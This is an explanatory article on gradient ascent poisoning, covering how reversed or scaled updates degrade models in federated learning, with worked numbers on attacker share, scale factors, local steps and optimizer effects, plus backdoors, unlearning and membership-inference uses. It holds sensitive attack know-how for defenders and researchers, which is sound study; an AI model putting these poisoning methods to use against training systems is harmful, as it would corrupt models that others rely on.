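# Gradient ascent as a poisoning mechanism: how reversed updates degrade a trained model

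## Gradient descent, shared training and what it means to reverse an update

Gradient ascent poisoning damages a machine-learning model during training by moving its parameters in the direction that increases its errors. The parameters are the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Ordinary training adjusts them through many small updates, each of which normally lowers the error a little. Reversing an update's sign makes it raise the error instead. An attacker or a fault may cause the reversal, and the model's own operator sometimes reverses updates on purpose to erase data from the model. The threat arises mainly where many parties train one model together, because the updates then come from machines that the model's owner does not control.

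### Loss, gradient and the descent step

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce the loss, L(θ), which measures how badly the model performs on given data. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and always outputs its value, and the correct answer is 3. A common choice of loss is the squared error, L(θ) = (θ − 3)². At θ = 5, the loss is 4.

The gradient g is the slope of the loss at the current parameter. Here it is 2(θ − 3), which is 4 at θ = 5. Because the slope is positive, a small decrease in θ lowers the loss. Gradient descent makes this change with the update θ − ηg, where the learning rate η, usually small, scales the step. With η = 0.1, the parameter goes from 5 to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Gradient ascent uses the same data, gradient and learning rate but reverses the sign of the update, giving θ + ηg. The parameter then goes from 5 to 5.4 and the loss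 rises from 4 to 5.76.

The slope describes the loss only near the current point, so a descent step that is too long can increase the loss. With η = 1.2, the descent update moves the parameter from 5 to 0.2, past the correct answer, and the loss rises to 7.84. A rising loss therefore does not prove that someone reversed an update.

In a real model the gradient is a vector with one slope for each parameter, and it points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Reversing it changes the sign of every entry but leaves the vector's length unchanged. Computing the gradient over all the training data takes a lot of computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random sample at each step. Even correctly computed estimates therefore scatter around the true gradient, so a server checking for attacks has no exact value to compare an odd-looking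 gradient with.

### A round of federated learning

In federated learning, participants compute updates on their own data and a server combines the updates into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to train on data such as the photographs and typed messages on people's phones, which the owners may not want to send off the device.

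In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current parameters. Each participant computes the gradient on its own examples and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to participants with more examples, then multiplies the average by η and subtracts the result from the parameters. Suppose three phones hold equal amounts of data, their correct answers in the one-parameter example are 4, 3 and 2, and the shared parameter is 5. Their gradients are 2, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so with η = 0.1 the server moves the parameter to 4.6, the same value it would reach by pooling the data and taking one descent step.

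The server's formula always subtracts what participants send, and a participant cannot change that. But if a participant sends −g instead of g, its contribution becomes an ascent step, because subtracting −g adds g.

Phones have slow connections, so McMahan and colleagues also proposed a variant, federated averaging, in which each participant takes several descent steps locally and sends the resulting parameters to the server to average. They reported that it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. In this variant the update is a change in the parameters rather than a single gradient, so "reversing" it can mean either negating the change or taking ascent steps locally. In the example with the correct answer 3, two local descent steps lead from 5 to 4.28, a change of −0.72. A participant that negates this change reports 5.72, while one that takes two ascent steps reports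 5.88, because the slope is steeper farther from 3. Both methods move the parameter in the same direction here, but in a model with many parameters their directions may differ somewhat.

The server receives only the updates, not the data behind them, so it cannot recompute a gradient to check it. McMahan and colleagues mentioned clients that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a deployed system, but left the matter outside the scope of their work. Much of the later research on security concerns the aggregation rule, the formula the server uses to combine many updates into one. The simplest rule is the average, but servers can use others, such as the median, that give less weight to extreme values.

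### Who can reverse an update

The standard vocabulary comes from *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which considers a reliable server and a number of workers, some of them Byzantine. In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may behave in any way. A Byzantine worker may therefore send a vector of any length and direction, including a reversed gradient.

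A malicious participant needs only control over its own outgoing message and a direction to reverse. The easiest direction to obtain is its own gradient, which it can compute from its own data and the parameters that the server sends to everyone. This is the idea behind sign flipping, which *EnCAgg* (2026) describes as reversing the sign of honest gradients to induce "inverse learning". If data differ a great deal between participants, however, the attacker's own gradient may be a poor guide to what the others are sending. The attacker can instead estimate the average honest update and send the opposite, as in one of the attacks that *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reviews. The attacker can also make the reversed gradient c times as long as an honest one, where c is the scale factor.

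Analyses differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and every vector that the honest workers propose, and that they can collude. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes somewhat less. Its attacker knows the current parameters and the server's method but cannot see the honest contributions, so it estimates them from a separate dataset of the same kind. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. It is reassuring when a defence survives such an attacker, but an attack that succeeds only with full knowledge is weaker evidence about what would happen in practice.

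The other large assumption is the attacker share α, the fraction of participants that the attacker controls. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume a share below one half. That limit is generous to the attacker in a service with many thousands of phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues questioned whether the threat models in the literature fit production systems. They argued that attacks on overall accuracy are the relevant ones in production, but that simple defences can make poisoning much less effective than earlier work implied.

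Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model partly with crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biased samples of data, none of which requires an attacker. Most of these faults would produce noise or a missing vector, which their server treats as zero, rather than an exact reversal. But a programming mistake that maximises where it should minimise would reverse every gradient the machine sends, and the server would receive the same vectors that a deliberate sign flipper would send.

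An attacker who tampers with the connection between a participant and the server needs even less information than a malicious participant, because changing the sign of each number in a message takes no training data and no copy of the model. Getting access to the message is harder, since ordinary encryption and authentication would stop an outsider from altering it unnoticed. The server cannot distinguish a vector altered on the way from one that a Byzantine participant sent.

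The operator of the model controls the parameters directly, so its updates don't pass through an aggregation rule. It usually takes a reversed step because someone has asked it to delete data. Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data, the forget set, had never been part of its training. The result is compared with the retrained model, which the operator would get by training from scratch on the remaining data, the retain set. Ascent on the forget set is a substitute that takes far less compute than retraining and needs only the model and the forget set. A person who files deletion requests can cause the operator to take a reversed step without controlling the parameters or the code, by choosing which data to contribute and which to withdraw.

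An attacker may also have access only to training data and be unable to send updates. NIST calls this data poisoning, as opposed to model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters or, in federated learning, sends malicious updates. A poisoned example affects the model only through the gradient that honest training computes from it, so the attacker cannot choose the update directly. *XFED* (2026) states that data poisoning has been only minimally effective at reducing the accuracy of a federated model. Bouaziz and colleagues dispute the general claim, at least for an attacker who can adapt the poisoned data at every step.

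### Three uses of the term

Security researchers use the phrase "gradient ascent" for three different procedures, and it is easy to confuse them because the mathematics looks so similar.

Gradient ascent here means moving the model's parameters in order to damage it. In the Gradient Ascent attack defined by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker sends a vector that makes the average of all contributions, honest and malicious, point opposite to the average honest gradient. When the server subtracts this average, the expected result is θ plus a positive multiple of ηg. This condition is stricter than sign flipping, because one negated gradient among many honest ones may only shorten the average, leaving the shared model to descend more slowly.

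An older attack applies gradient ascent to a training example rather than to the model's parameters. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. The attacker adds one training example with the wrong label, then adjusts the example in steps. At each step, the attacker retrains the classifier, computes how its loss on a separate validation set would change if the example moved slightly, and shifts the example in the direction that raises this loss. The classifier itself is trained normally throughout. In experiments on handwritten digits with 100 training images, one such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs presented. A mislabelled 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. The training sets were very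 small and results varied considerably between runs, but the experiment shows that ascent can do harm without access to the parameters.

The remaining use does change the parameters, by the same formula as a damaging ascent step, but its purpose is to extract information. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) used it to test whether a particular record was in another participant's training data. Their attacker raises the loss on that record and uploads the altered parameters. If an honest participant holds the record, its training abruptly pushes the loss back down; otherwise the loss changes gradually. In an image classification test where guessing would be right half the time, a participant who only observed the shared model identified membership with 72.2% accuracy, and one who used ascent reached 76.7%, a modest gain. *Loss Landscape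 Poisoning* (2026) describes a related privacy attack, in which a malicious participant raises the loss on text similar to a secret so that another participant's honest training makes the shared model memorise the secret.

These privacy attacks apply gradient ascent to a few selected records, whereas a participant who wants to ruin the model reverses the gradient of the loss on the whole task. Both use the formula θ + ηg, so identifying an attack also requires knowing which data the loss is computed on.

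### Availability attacks and backdoors

An availability attack aims to make the model useless in general. NIST describes availability poisoning as indiscriminate degradation on all inputs, and many papers on federated learning call such attacks untargeted. The terms overlap but are not quite identical. For Bouaziz and colleagues, a full availability attack leaves the model unusable, for instance no better than guessing. An untargeted attack that lowers accuracy by a few points would not meet this definition. They treat merely stalling training as a separate, milder aim. Stalling still matters because training a large model is expensive.

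A backdoor is a planted error that appears only under conditions the attacker chooses. For example, an image classifier might work normally except on pictures with a small patch in the corner, which it assigns to a class the attacker selected. *XFED* regards untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can cripple a model entirely. That seems right about the extent of the damage, but backdoors seem easier to overlook. NIST observes that the usual performance measures tend to reveal availability poisoning, since accuracy drops visibly, while a backdoored model can pass the same tests.

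Backdoor and availability attacks also differ in how they use the gradient. To plant a backdoor, an attacker normally performs gradient descent on a custom loss that rewards both the planted error and good performance elsewhere. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that averaging cancels most of the attacker's update, and that the attacker can overcome this by scaling up the update until it replaces the shared model. An abnormally large update may therefore come from either kind of attack. Reversing the gradient of the ordinary loss suits an availability attack because the attacker doesn't need the model to learn any alternative behaviour.

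## What repeated ascent steps do to the loss

How much harm a reversed gradient does depends on the shape of the loss around the current parameters. In the simplest case, one updater changes one model directly, with no server to average or filter the updates. At each step the updater supplies a vector u, and the parameters change from θ to θ − ηu. Setting u to the gradient g gives descent, and setting it to −g gives ascent.

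### Direction and length of a single step

Predicting the effect of a whole step requires, besides the gradient, a limit on how fast the slope can change. A loss has smoothness constant M if moving the parameters by some distance never changes the gradient by more than M times that distance. For such a loss, a standard inequality limits the change from one step:

L(θ − ηu) − L(θ) ≤ −η⟨g, u⟩ + Mη²‖u‖²/2

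Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, and ⟨g, u⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when u and g point in roughly the same direction and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. The first-order part, −η⟨g, u⟩, is the change in loss if the slope stayed constant along the step. Because the slope can vary, the true change can be above or below the first-order part by at most the second-order part, Mη²‖u‖²/2.

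Only the first-order part depends on the step's direction. It equals −η‖g‖² for a descent step, +η‖g‖² for an ascent step, and zero for a step perpendicular to the gradient. Making the step u ten times as long multiplies the first-order part by 10 and the second-order part by 100. The direction therefore determines the effect of a short step, but a long enough step can raise the loss in any direction.

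In the earlier example of the squared error (θ − 3)² at θ = 5 with η = 0.1, M is 2 and the inequality holds with equality. The first-order part has size 1.6 and the second-order part is 0.16, so ascent raises the loss by 1.76 while descent lowers it by 1.44. If the updater makes the vector ten times as long, both parts have size 16. Descent then overshoots the minimum and lands at θ = 1, where the loss is 4 again, while ascent moves the parameter to θ = 9, where the loss is 36.

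The inequality guarantees that a descent step lowers the loss as long as η is below 2/M. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove a version for optimizers that rescale the gradient, which most language-model training uses. They point out that the guaranteed improvement per unit of learning rate shrinks to zero as η approaches this limit. Ascent has no such limit. Wherever the loss curves upwards along the step, an ascent step raises it by at least η‖g‖², and a longer step raises it further.

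### Ten steps in a valley

Repeated steps are easiest to follow on the quadratic loss L = λθ²/2, whose minimum is at θ = 0. The curvature λ measures how fast the slope changes, so a larger λ makes the loss steeper on both sides of the minimum. The gradient is λθ. With learning rate η, a descent step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ and an ascent step multiplies it by 1 + ηλ. Each step multiplies the loss by the square of that factor. Starting from θ = 1 with η = 0.1, ten steps change the loss as follows.

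| Curvature λ | Loss after ten descent steps, as a multiple of the starting loss | Loss after ten ascent steps, as a multiple of the starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 1 | about 3.5 billion |

At λ = 10, descent reaches the minimum in a single step, while each ascent step doubles θ and quadruples the loss. At λ = 20, descent reaches the limit η = 2/λ and no longer makes progress, because each step flips the sign of θ and leaves the loss unchanged.

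A real model's loss has different curvatures in different directions, and ascent amplifies displacement fastest where the curvature is highest. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 1, with curvatures 1 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten ascent steps take the first to about 2.6 and the second to 1,024, so almost all the displacement is along the high-curvature direction. An attacker who repeats ascent steps therefore moves the model in a very damaging direction without having to search for it.

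Even the initial gradient tends to point toward directions of high curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) explains that the curvature along the gradient is an average of these eigenvalues, weighted by the square of the gradient's component in each direction. In the two-parameter example, the gradient is (1, 10), so the weighted average is 9.9, compared with a plain average of 5.5.

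Ascent starts slowly from a well-trained model. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, so an ascent step does nothing. If θ starts at 0.001 instead of 1, with λ = 1, the first step moves it by only 0.0001, and it takes 73 steps to reach 1. By then each step is roughly a thousand times as long as the first. With λ = 10, ten steps are enough. In practice, training stops near a minimum but not exactly at it, so some gradient remains. An attacker can also shorten the slow phase by lengthening the update vector.

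The quadratic also suggests that honest training can repair the damage quickly. At λ = 10, one descent step returns the parameter to zero from any distance, and at λ = 1, about nine descent steps undo ten ascent steps. This depends on the curvature staying the same however far the parameter moves. In a neural network the curvature varies, and ascent may move the parameters so far that descent then leads to a worse solution.

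Kalra and colleagues estimated the curvature of the loss in real models by taking the current update direction and finding the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. The search needs only five or six evaluations of the loss, so they could apply it to published checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The curvature increased during training. In smaller experiments with a constant learning rate, it rose until it was close to 2/η and then fluctuated around that value. At a curvature of 2/η, ηλ is 2, so under plain gradient descent a reversed update of ordinary length triples the displacement along the steepest direction, as in the last row of the table. The quadratic approximation will fail after a few such steps, but the first ones could do considerable damage.

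Zhou and colleagues describe a different trend early in training. In language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, the largest curvatures started high and then fell sharply. When the researchers raised the learning rate to its full value within 16 steps, the loss jumped or stalled even without reversed gradients. Kalra and colleagues also describe an initial fall in sharpness before the long rise, so the two findings partly agree. Neither group applied ascent steps, so we can only infer how much the timing of an attack matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates sharpness from the effect of small perturbations because computing it exactly is infeasible at billions of parameters. The estimate agreed closely with the exact value when the paper compared them on a model with 14 million parameters.

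### A loss without a ceiling

Most classifiers and language models train on the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This loss is far from quadratic. With two possible answers, the model computes a score s and sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p). In logistic regression, the simplest such model, s is the inner product of the parameters θ with the features x of an example. The gradient with respect to θ is therefore −(1 − p)x, and an ascent step changes θ by −η(1 − p)x.

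From the same point, a descent step and an ascent step have the same length, η(1 − p)‖x‖. Repeated descent steps shrink as the model improves, because they push p towards 1, while repeated ascent steps push p towards 0 and grow towards the constant length η‖x‖. Once p is small, each ascent step lowers the score by about η‖x‖² and raises the loss by about the same amount. The loss, −log p, has no maximum, so it places no limit on this increase.

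With a single feature of value 1, η = 0.1, and a model that gives the right answer a probability of 99%, the first ascent step changes the parameter by 0.001. The probability takes a little over a thousand steps to fall to 50%, but fewer than 60 more to fall to 1%. After that, every step adds close to 0.1 to the loss. A thousand further steps raise it from 4.6 to about 105, although the model's answer to this example has been wrong since the probability fell below 50%.

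Once the model misclassifies this example, later ascent steps can keep raising the loss but can't lower accuracy on the example any further. They still do harm, because they change parameters the model also uses for other examples, and because honest training must reverse the whole change in steps of the same limited size. Label flipping, which trains the model on the wrong answer, pushes a two-class model in the same direction, but its steps shrink toward zero once the model learns that answer.

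Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters of a logistic regression away from their starting point at a linear rate when there are no more examples than parameters and the examples overlap little in their features. The distance, measured by its effect on the scores, stays between two fixed multiples of the number of steps. Negative preference optimization, their alternative for unlearning, reduces this to logarithmic growth by shrinking the step as the answer becomes improbable.

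Zhang and colleagues also ran plain ascent on the language model Llama-2-7B after training it on invented author biographies. Ascent on 5% of the biographies soon reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the linear drift. That explanation is plausible, but a deep network differs from logistic regression. If the score is the product of two parameters, the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Once the right answer is improbable, ascent increases the magnitude of both at every step, so the steps grow exponentially even though the loss's slope with respect to the score stays constant. Networks with many layers contain many such products. The experiment also used AdamW, an optimizer that divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, which removes much of the slow start that ascent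 would otherwise have at a minimum.

### Gradient directions and random directions

An attacker without access to the gradient could push the parameters in a random direction instead, but a small step of the same length would typically change the loss much less. In a model with d parameters, a random vector v of length 1 spreads over all d directions, and its products with the entries of the gradient g partly cancel. The inner product ⟨g, v⟩ typically has a size of about ‖g‖/√d, compared with ‖g‖ for a unit vector along the gradient. With 7 billion parameters, that makes it about 84,000 times smaller. Its sign is also random, so half of all random directions lower the loss slightly at first.

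The second-order part of the rise in loss is also smaller for a random step than for a step in the worst direction. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) distinguishes the rise along the worst direction from the average rise over random directions. For a short step of a given length from a minimum, the first is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the second to the mean of all the eigenvalues. Suppose that 100 out of a million directions have curvature 10 and the rest are flat. The mean curvature is then 0.001, so a random step must be 100 times as long as a step in a steep direction to raise the loss equally on average.

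However, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) observed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that a model loses much of its accuracy even when its parameters move in a random direction, if they move far enough. In the supplement to the 2025 conference version, Xie and colleagues add noise along one random direction to an accurate model that sorts customers' purchase records into 100 classes, and plot the test error against the length of the noise. In their attack, malicious participants pick a random direction at the start and push along it in every round. Keeping the direction fixed moves the model much further, since a hundred equal steps in independent random directions end up only about ten step lengths from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction cover the full hundred. Six random directions, tried against three defences on a ten-class image task,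 produced error rates between 81% and 90%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

Language models show the same contrast between directions at a far larger scale. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to every parameter of Qwen2.5-7B and tested what the model could still do. Its coding score was 0.88 without noise and 0.80 with a noise standard deviation of 0.003 per parameter, then fell to 0.54 at 0.0045, 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Over 7 billion parameters, a standard deviation of 0.003 adds up to a displacement of about 250.

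They then searched for the worst direction by repeated gradient steps, rescaling the vector each time to the length of the random one. Scores on all the tests had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted along this direction. The worst direction is therefore far more damaging than a random one, but the experiment doesn't show how much more, because the collapse happened before the first plotted point.

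A theorem in the same work suggests how large the gap could be. If a model's score runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over random noise with standard deviation σ in each parameter, moving the parameters a distance r in any direction changes that average by at most r/(σ√(2π)). Qwen2.5-7B still averaged at least 0.9 on a safety test with σ = 0.003. At that noise level, the bound no longer rules out total collapse once r reaches about 0.0075, while the random noise itself moves the parameters more than 30,000 times as far. This ratio grows in proportion to √d, as does the ratio between the first-order effects. However, it compares a proven guarantee with a measured tolerance, and an actual attack might need to move the parameters much further than 0.0075.

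The flat region that Chen and colleagues found around the trained parameters is partly a result of how they scored the model. Their tests count each answer as right or wrong, and a small loss of confidence often leaves the answer unchanged. When they instead scored the model by the probability it gave the correct text, the results worsened smoothly from the start. An operator watching the loss could therefore notice ascent steps earlier than one watching only test scores. Chen and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the flat region, because the noise often changed an answer's wording while its conclusion remained correct. The region was also wider in larger Qwen models. Those with 0.5 billion parameters had hardly any flat region, and it was nearly twice as wide at 32 billion as at 7 billion. These results are reassuring about random disturbances, but performance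 dropped steeply along the worst direction in every model they tested.

The direction of the updates also determines which abilities the model loses. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps to comply with harmful requests. Moving the parameters along the resulting direction quickly destroyed the model's safety behaviour but left its mathematics and coding scores intact over the same range. An attacker who reverses a gradient from a narrow set of examples may likewise damage mainly the abilities those examples use, at least for the first few steps.

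### Reversals that leave a working model

Some training methods take an ascent step at every iteration and improve the model by doing so. Sharpness-aware minimization, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) recounts, goes back to Foret and colleagues, who proposed to minimise the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters instead of the loss at the parameters themselves. Finding the true worst point would take too much computation, so the method moves a distance ρ along the gradient, measures the gradient there, returns to the original parameters and uses the measured gradient for an ordinary descent step:

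θ → θ − η∇L(θ + ρg/‖g‖)

In the quadratic valley with λ = 10, a trial step of 0.05 uphill from θ = 1 raises the gradient from 10 to 10.5. With λ = 1, the same step raises it from 1 to 1.05. The increase is ten times as large in the steeper valley, and over time this effect steers a model with many parameters towards flatter regions. Wen and colleagues proved that, for a small trial step ρ and learning rate η, sharpness-aware minimization reduces the largest curvature when each step uses all the training data, and the average curvature when each step uses a single example. The ascent does no damage because the method discards the displaced parameters and keeps only the gradient measured there.

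Flatter regions might also make a model more resistant to reversed updates, because the second-order part of the damage would be smaller. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters under constant random noise, which widened its flat region. The model then lost less of its earlier ability when trained on other data. They did not test it against gradient ascent, and tolerance of random noise gives only weak protection against updates in a chosen direction.

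A model trained on a reversed objective can still write coherent text, as a sign error at OpenAI showed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training a language model to write text that human raters would like. The objective combined a reward, which predicted the raters' judgement, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and training continued to favour natural language. A single reversal of the penalty would have rewarded drift, so the reported outcome suggests that the penalty's sign changed twice. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when continuing an innocent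 opening.

Zhang and colleagues' collapsed model had no constraint keeping it near its starting point, and it lost the ability to write. OpenAI's model stayed fluent because the penalty kept it close to ordinary language while the reversed reward determined what it wrote about. Checks for broken text would have missed the fault, but any rater reading the samples would have seen it. OpenAI's researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after training had finished.

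## How a reversed update acts when the server takes an average

In federated learning, the server combines an attacker's vector with everyone else's before updating the model, so the damage depends on how much of the attacker's vector remains in the combined update. If the server takes a plain average, a single participant who can send a vector of any length controls the result completely. A minority that sends reversed gradients of ordinary length only slows training, at least when every participant takes one step per round.

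### Control of the average by one participant

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no linear combination of updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant. A linear combination multiplies each participant's vector by a fixed weight and adds the results. If n participants send the vectors V₁ to Vₙ, the server computes

F = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where none of the weights is zero. Suppose the last participant is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

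Vₙ = (U − w₁V₁ − … − wₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / wₙ

When the server multiplies this by wₙ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and F equals U.

An ordinary average gives each of the n updates a weight of 1/n. If nine honest participants send g and a tenth wants the average to be −g, the tenth must send −19g so that the ten vectors add up to −10g. A shorter vector is enough if the attacker only wants the average to point backwards. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives an example in which the attacker cancels the honest vectors and adds one more −g. With ten participants, the attacker sends −10g, which makes the average −0.1g.

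The proof also covers averages that weight participants by their number of examples. If participants report that number themselves, an attacker can gain influence by overstating it, without sending a longer vector. Momentum doesn't protect the server either, because it adds a fraction of earlier averages to the current one, and the result is still a linear combination of updates.

The attacker must know every other vector and every weight to produce U exactly, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Approximate knowledge is nearly as good, because in an ordinary average of n vectors, the result differs from U by only 1/n of the attacker's error in estimating the sum of the honest vectors.

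The same argument holds for each parameter, because the server averages each one separately. Xie and colleagues apply this to messages tampered with on their way to the server. One altered number per parameter is enough to control the average, even if the altered numbers are spread over many participants' messages and no participant's vector is entirely wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could cancel the attack by giving the Byzantine participant a weight of zero, but it would have to know which participant that is. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to cancel the attack when the server can choose which data each machine processes. Several machines compute the same sum of gradients, and the server takes a majority vote. A reversed gradient is outvoted whatever its length, so the server recovers exactly the sum it would have had without an attack.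 This takes extra computation, because tolerating s attackers with certainty requires the machines to compute each gradient at least 2s + 1 times, or seven times for three attackers. The method suits a company's own computing cluster better than federated learning, where participants keep their data to themselves.

### How long a reversed gradient has to be

Now suppose the attackers' vectors have a limited length. Every honest participant sends the same gradient g, and a share α of the participants sends −cg. The average is

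(1 − α)g − αcg = (1 − α − αc)g

The server subtracts this from the parameters, so the model moves uphill on the loss only if the factor in brackets is negative, which happens when c exceeds (1 − α)/α.

| Attacker share α | Scale factor c above which the average reverses | Remaining speed of descent when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 98% |
| 10% | 9 | 80% |
| 20% | 4 | 60% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 40% |
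| 40% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% |

When the attackers don't lengthen their gradients, the factor is 1 − 2α, which is positive as long as they are a minority, so the attack has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. In the valley with curvature 1 and η = 0.1, honest training multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9 in each round. If 10% of the participants reverse their gradients, the multiplier becomes 0.92, and halving the distance takes nine rounds instead of seven. A crashed participant whose missing vector the server counts as zero slows training half as much as one that sends −g.

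Near the threshold, small changes in the length of the reversed vectors change the outcome. Let c be that length as a multiple of the honest length. With a 10% share of reversed vectors, c = 8 leaves a tenth of the normal descent step, c = 9 stops training, and c = 10 produces a small ascent step. At c = 19, the model ascends as fast as it would normally descend. With a 1% share, c must exceed 99 to produce ascent. Bouaziz and colleagues, whose attack does not fix the vector length, found that a 1% share of malicious gradients can suffice for their attack.

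Because of noise, even an unscaled reversal does more harm than the factor 1 − 2α suggests. Each honest vector is g plus random sampling error. Reversing the vector changes the sign of the error but not its typical size, so the attack multiplies the useful part of the average by 1 − 2α and leaves the noise as large as before. To restore the original ratio of useful signal to noise, participants would need 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many examples per round, which is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% attacker share and 25 times as many at 40%. A higher learning rate could make up the lost speed, but it would also amplify the noise.

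### Several local steps in one round

When participants take several steps before reporting, as they do in federated averaging, a reversed update can be much larger than an honest one. Suppose the loss is L = θ²/2, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the shared parameter starts at 1. An honest participant that takes 20 descent steps multiplies the parameter by 0.9 at each step and ends near 0.12. An attacker that takes 20 ascent steps multiplies it by 1.1 at each step and ends near 6.73. With the same learning rate and number of steps, the attacker moves the parameter by 5.73 and the honest participant by 0.88, a ratio of about 6.5.

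If attackers make up 14% of the participants, the average is 0.86 × 0.12 + 0.14 × 6.73, or about 1.05. The shared parameter has therefore moved away from the minimum, and the next round multiplies it by 1.05 again. The break-even share of attackers is about 13.3%, compared with 50% when every participant takes a single step.

| Local steps per round | Share of attackers above which the shared parameter moves away from the minimum |
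|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.8% |

The imbalance arises because honest participants can't usefully move the parameter farther than the distance to the minimum, however many steps they take, while an ascending participant has no such limit. An attacker that trains honestly and then negates its total change would report a change of 1.88 in this example, and such attackers would still have to make up half of the participants to stop progress.

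The break-even share also depends on the curvature. With 20 steps and a curvature of 0.1, it is about 45%. With a curvature of 10, honest participants reach the minimum in one step and the attacker ends about a million times as far from the minimum as it started, so the break-even share is about one in a million. In a model with many parameters, the average can therefore move uphill in steep directions while still moving downhill in flat ones.

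A quadratic loss exaggerates the effect for simple classifiers. With the two-class loss −log p from the logistic regression example, one feature of value 1 and a starting p of 0.5, 20 steps at η = 0.1 raise the honest score by 0.80 and lower the attacker's by 1.26, so the break-even share is 39%. In networks with several layers, ascent steps can grow exponentially, which they don't on this loss, and the break-even share may be lower. The 13% figure therefore applies only to the quadratic example, but it shows that a small minority can defeat a server that only averages, even if no participant multiplies its update before sending it.

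### The server's optimizer

In plain gradient descent, the size of the step is proportional to the length of the average, so an average a thousand times as long produces a step a thousand times as long. Some servers instead treat the average as a gradient and feed it to Adam, an optimizer that largely removes differences in length. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + τ), where τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

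If an attack multiplies every average by the same positive factor, the step barely changes as long as √v is much larger than τ, because m and √v are both multiplied by that factor and it cancels. A negative factor reverses the step without changing its length. For an attacker share of 10% and a steady gradient without noise, the steps compare as follows.

| Scale factor c | Plain descent, relative to a normal step | Adam, relative to a normal step |
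|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 1,000 | −99.1 | −1 |

Adam thus protects training when the reversed update is too weak to reverse the average, and limits the harm when the reversed update is extremely long. When the update is just strong enough to reverse the average, Adam increases the harm by scaling a small ascent step up to full length. Noisy gradients weaken the protection below this threshold, because the noise keeps √v large while m shrinks, so some of the slowdown returns.

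Adam also normalises each parameter's update separately. If the attackers' vectors are not exact opposites of the honest ones, the average may change sign for some parameters and not for others, and Adam then moves both sets of parameters by similar amounts. Parameters with small honest gradients are the easiest to reverse, but changing them raises the loss least.

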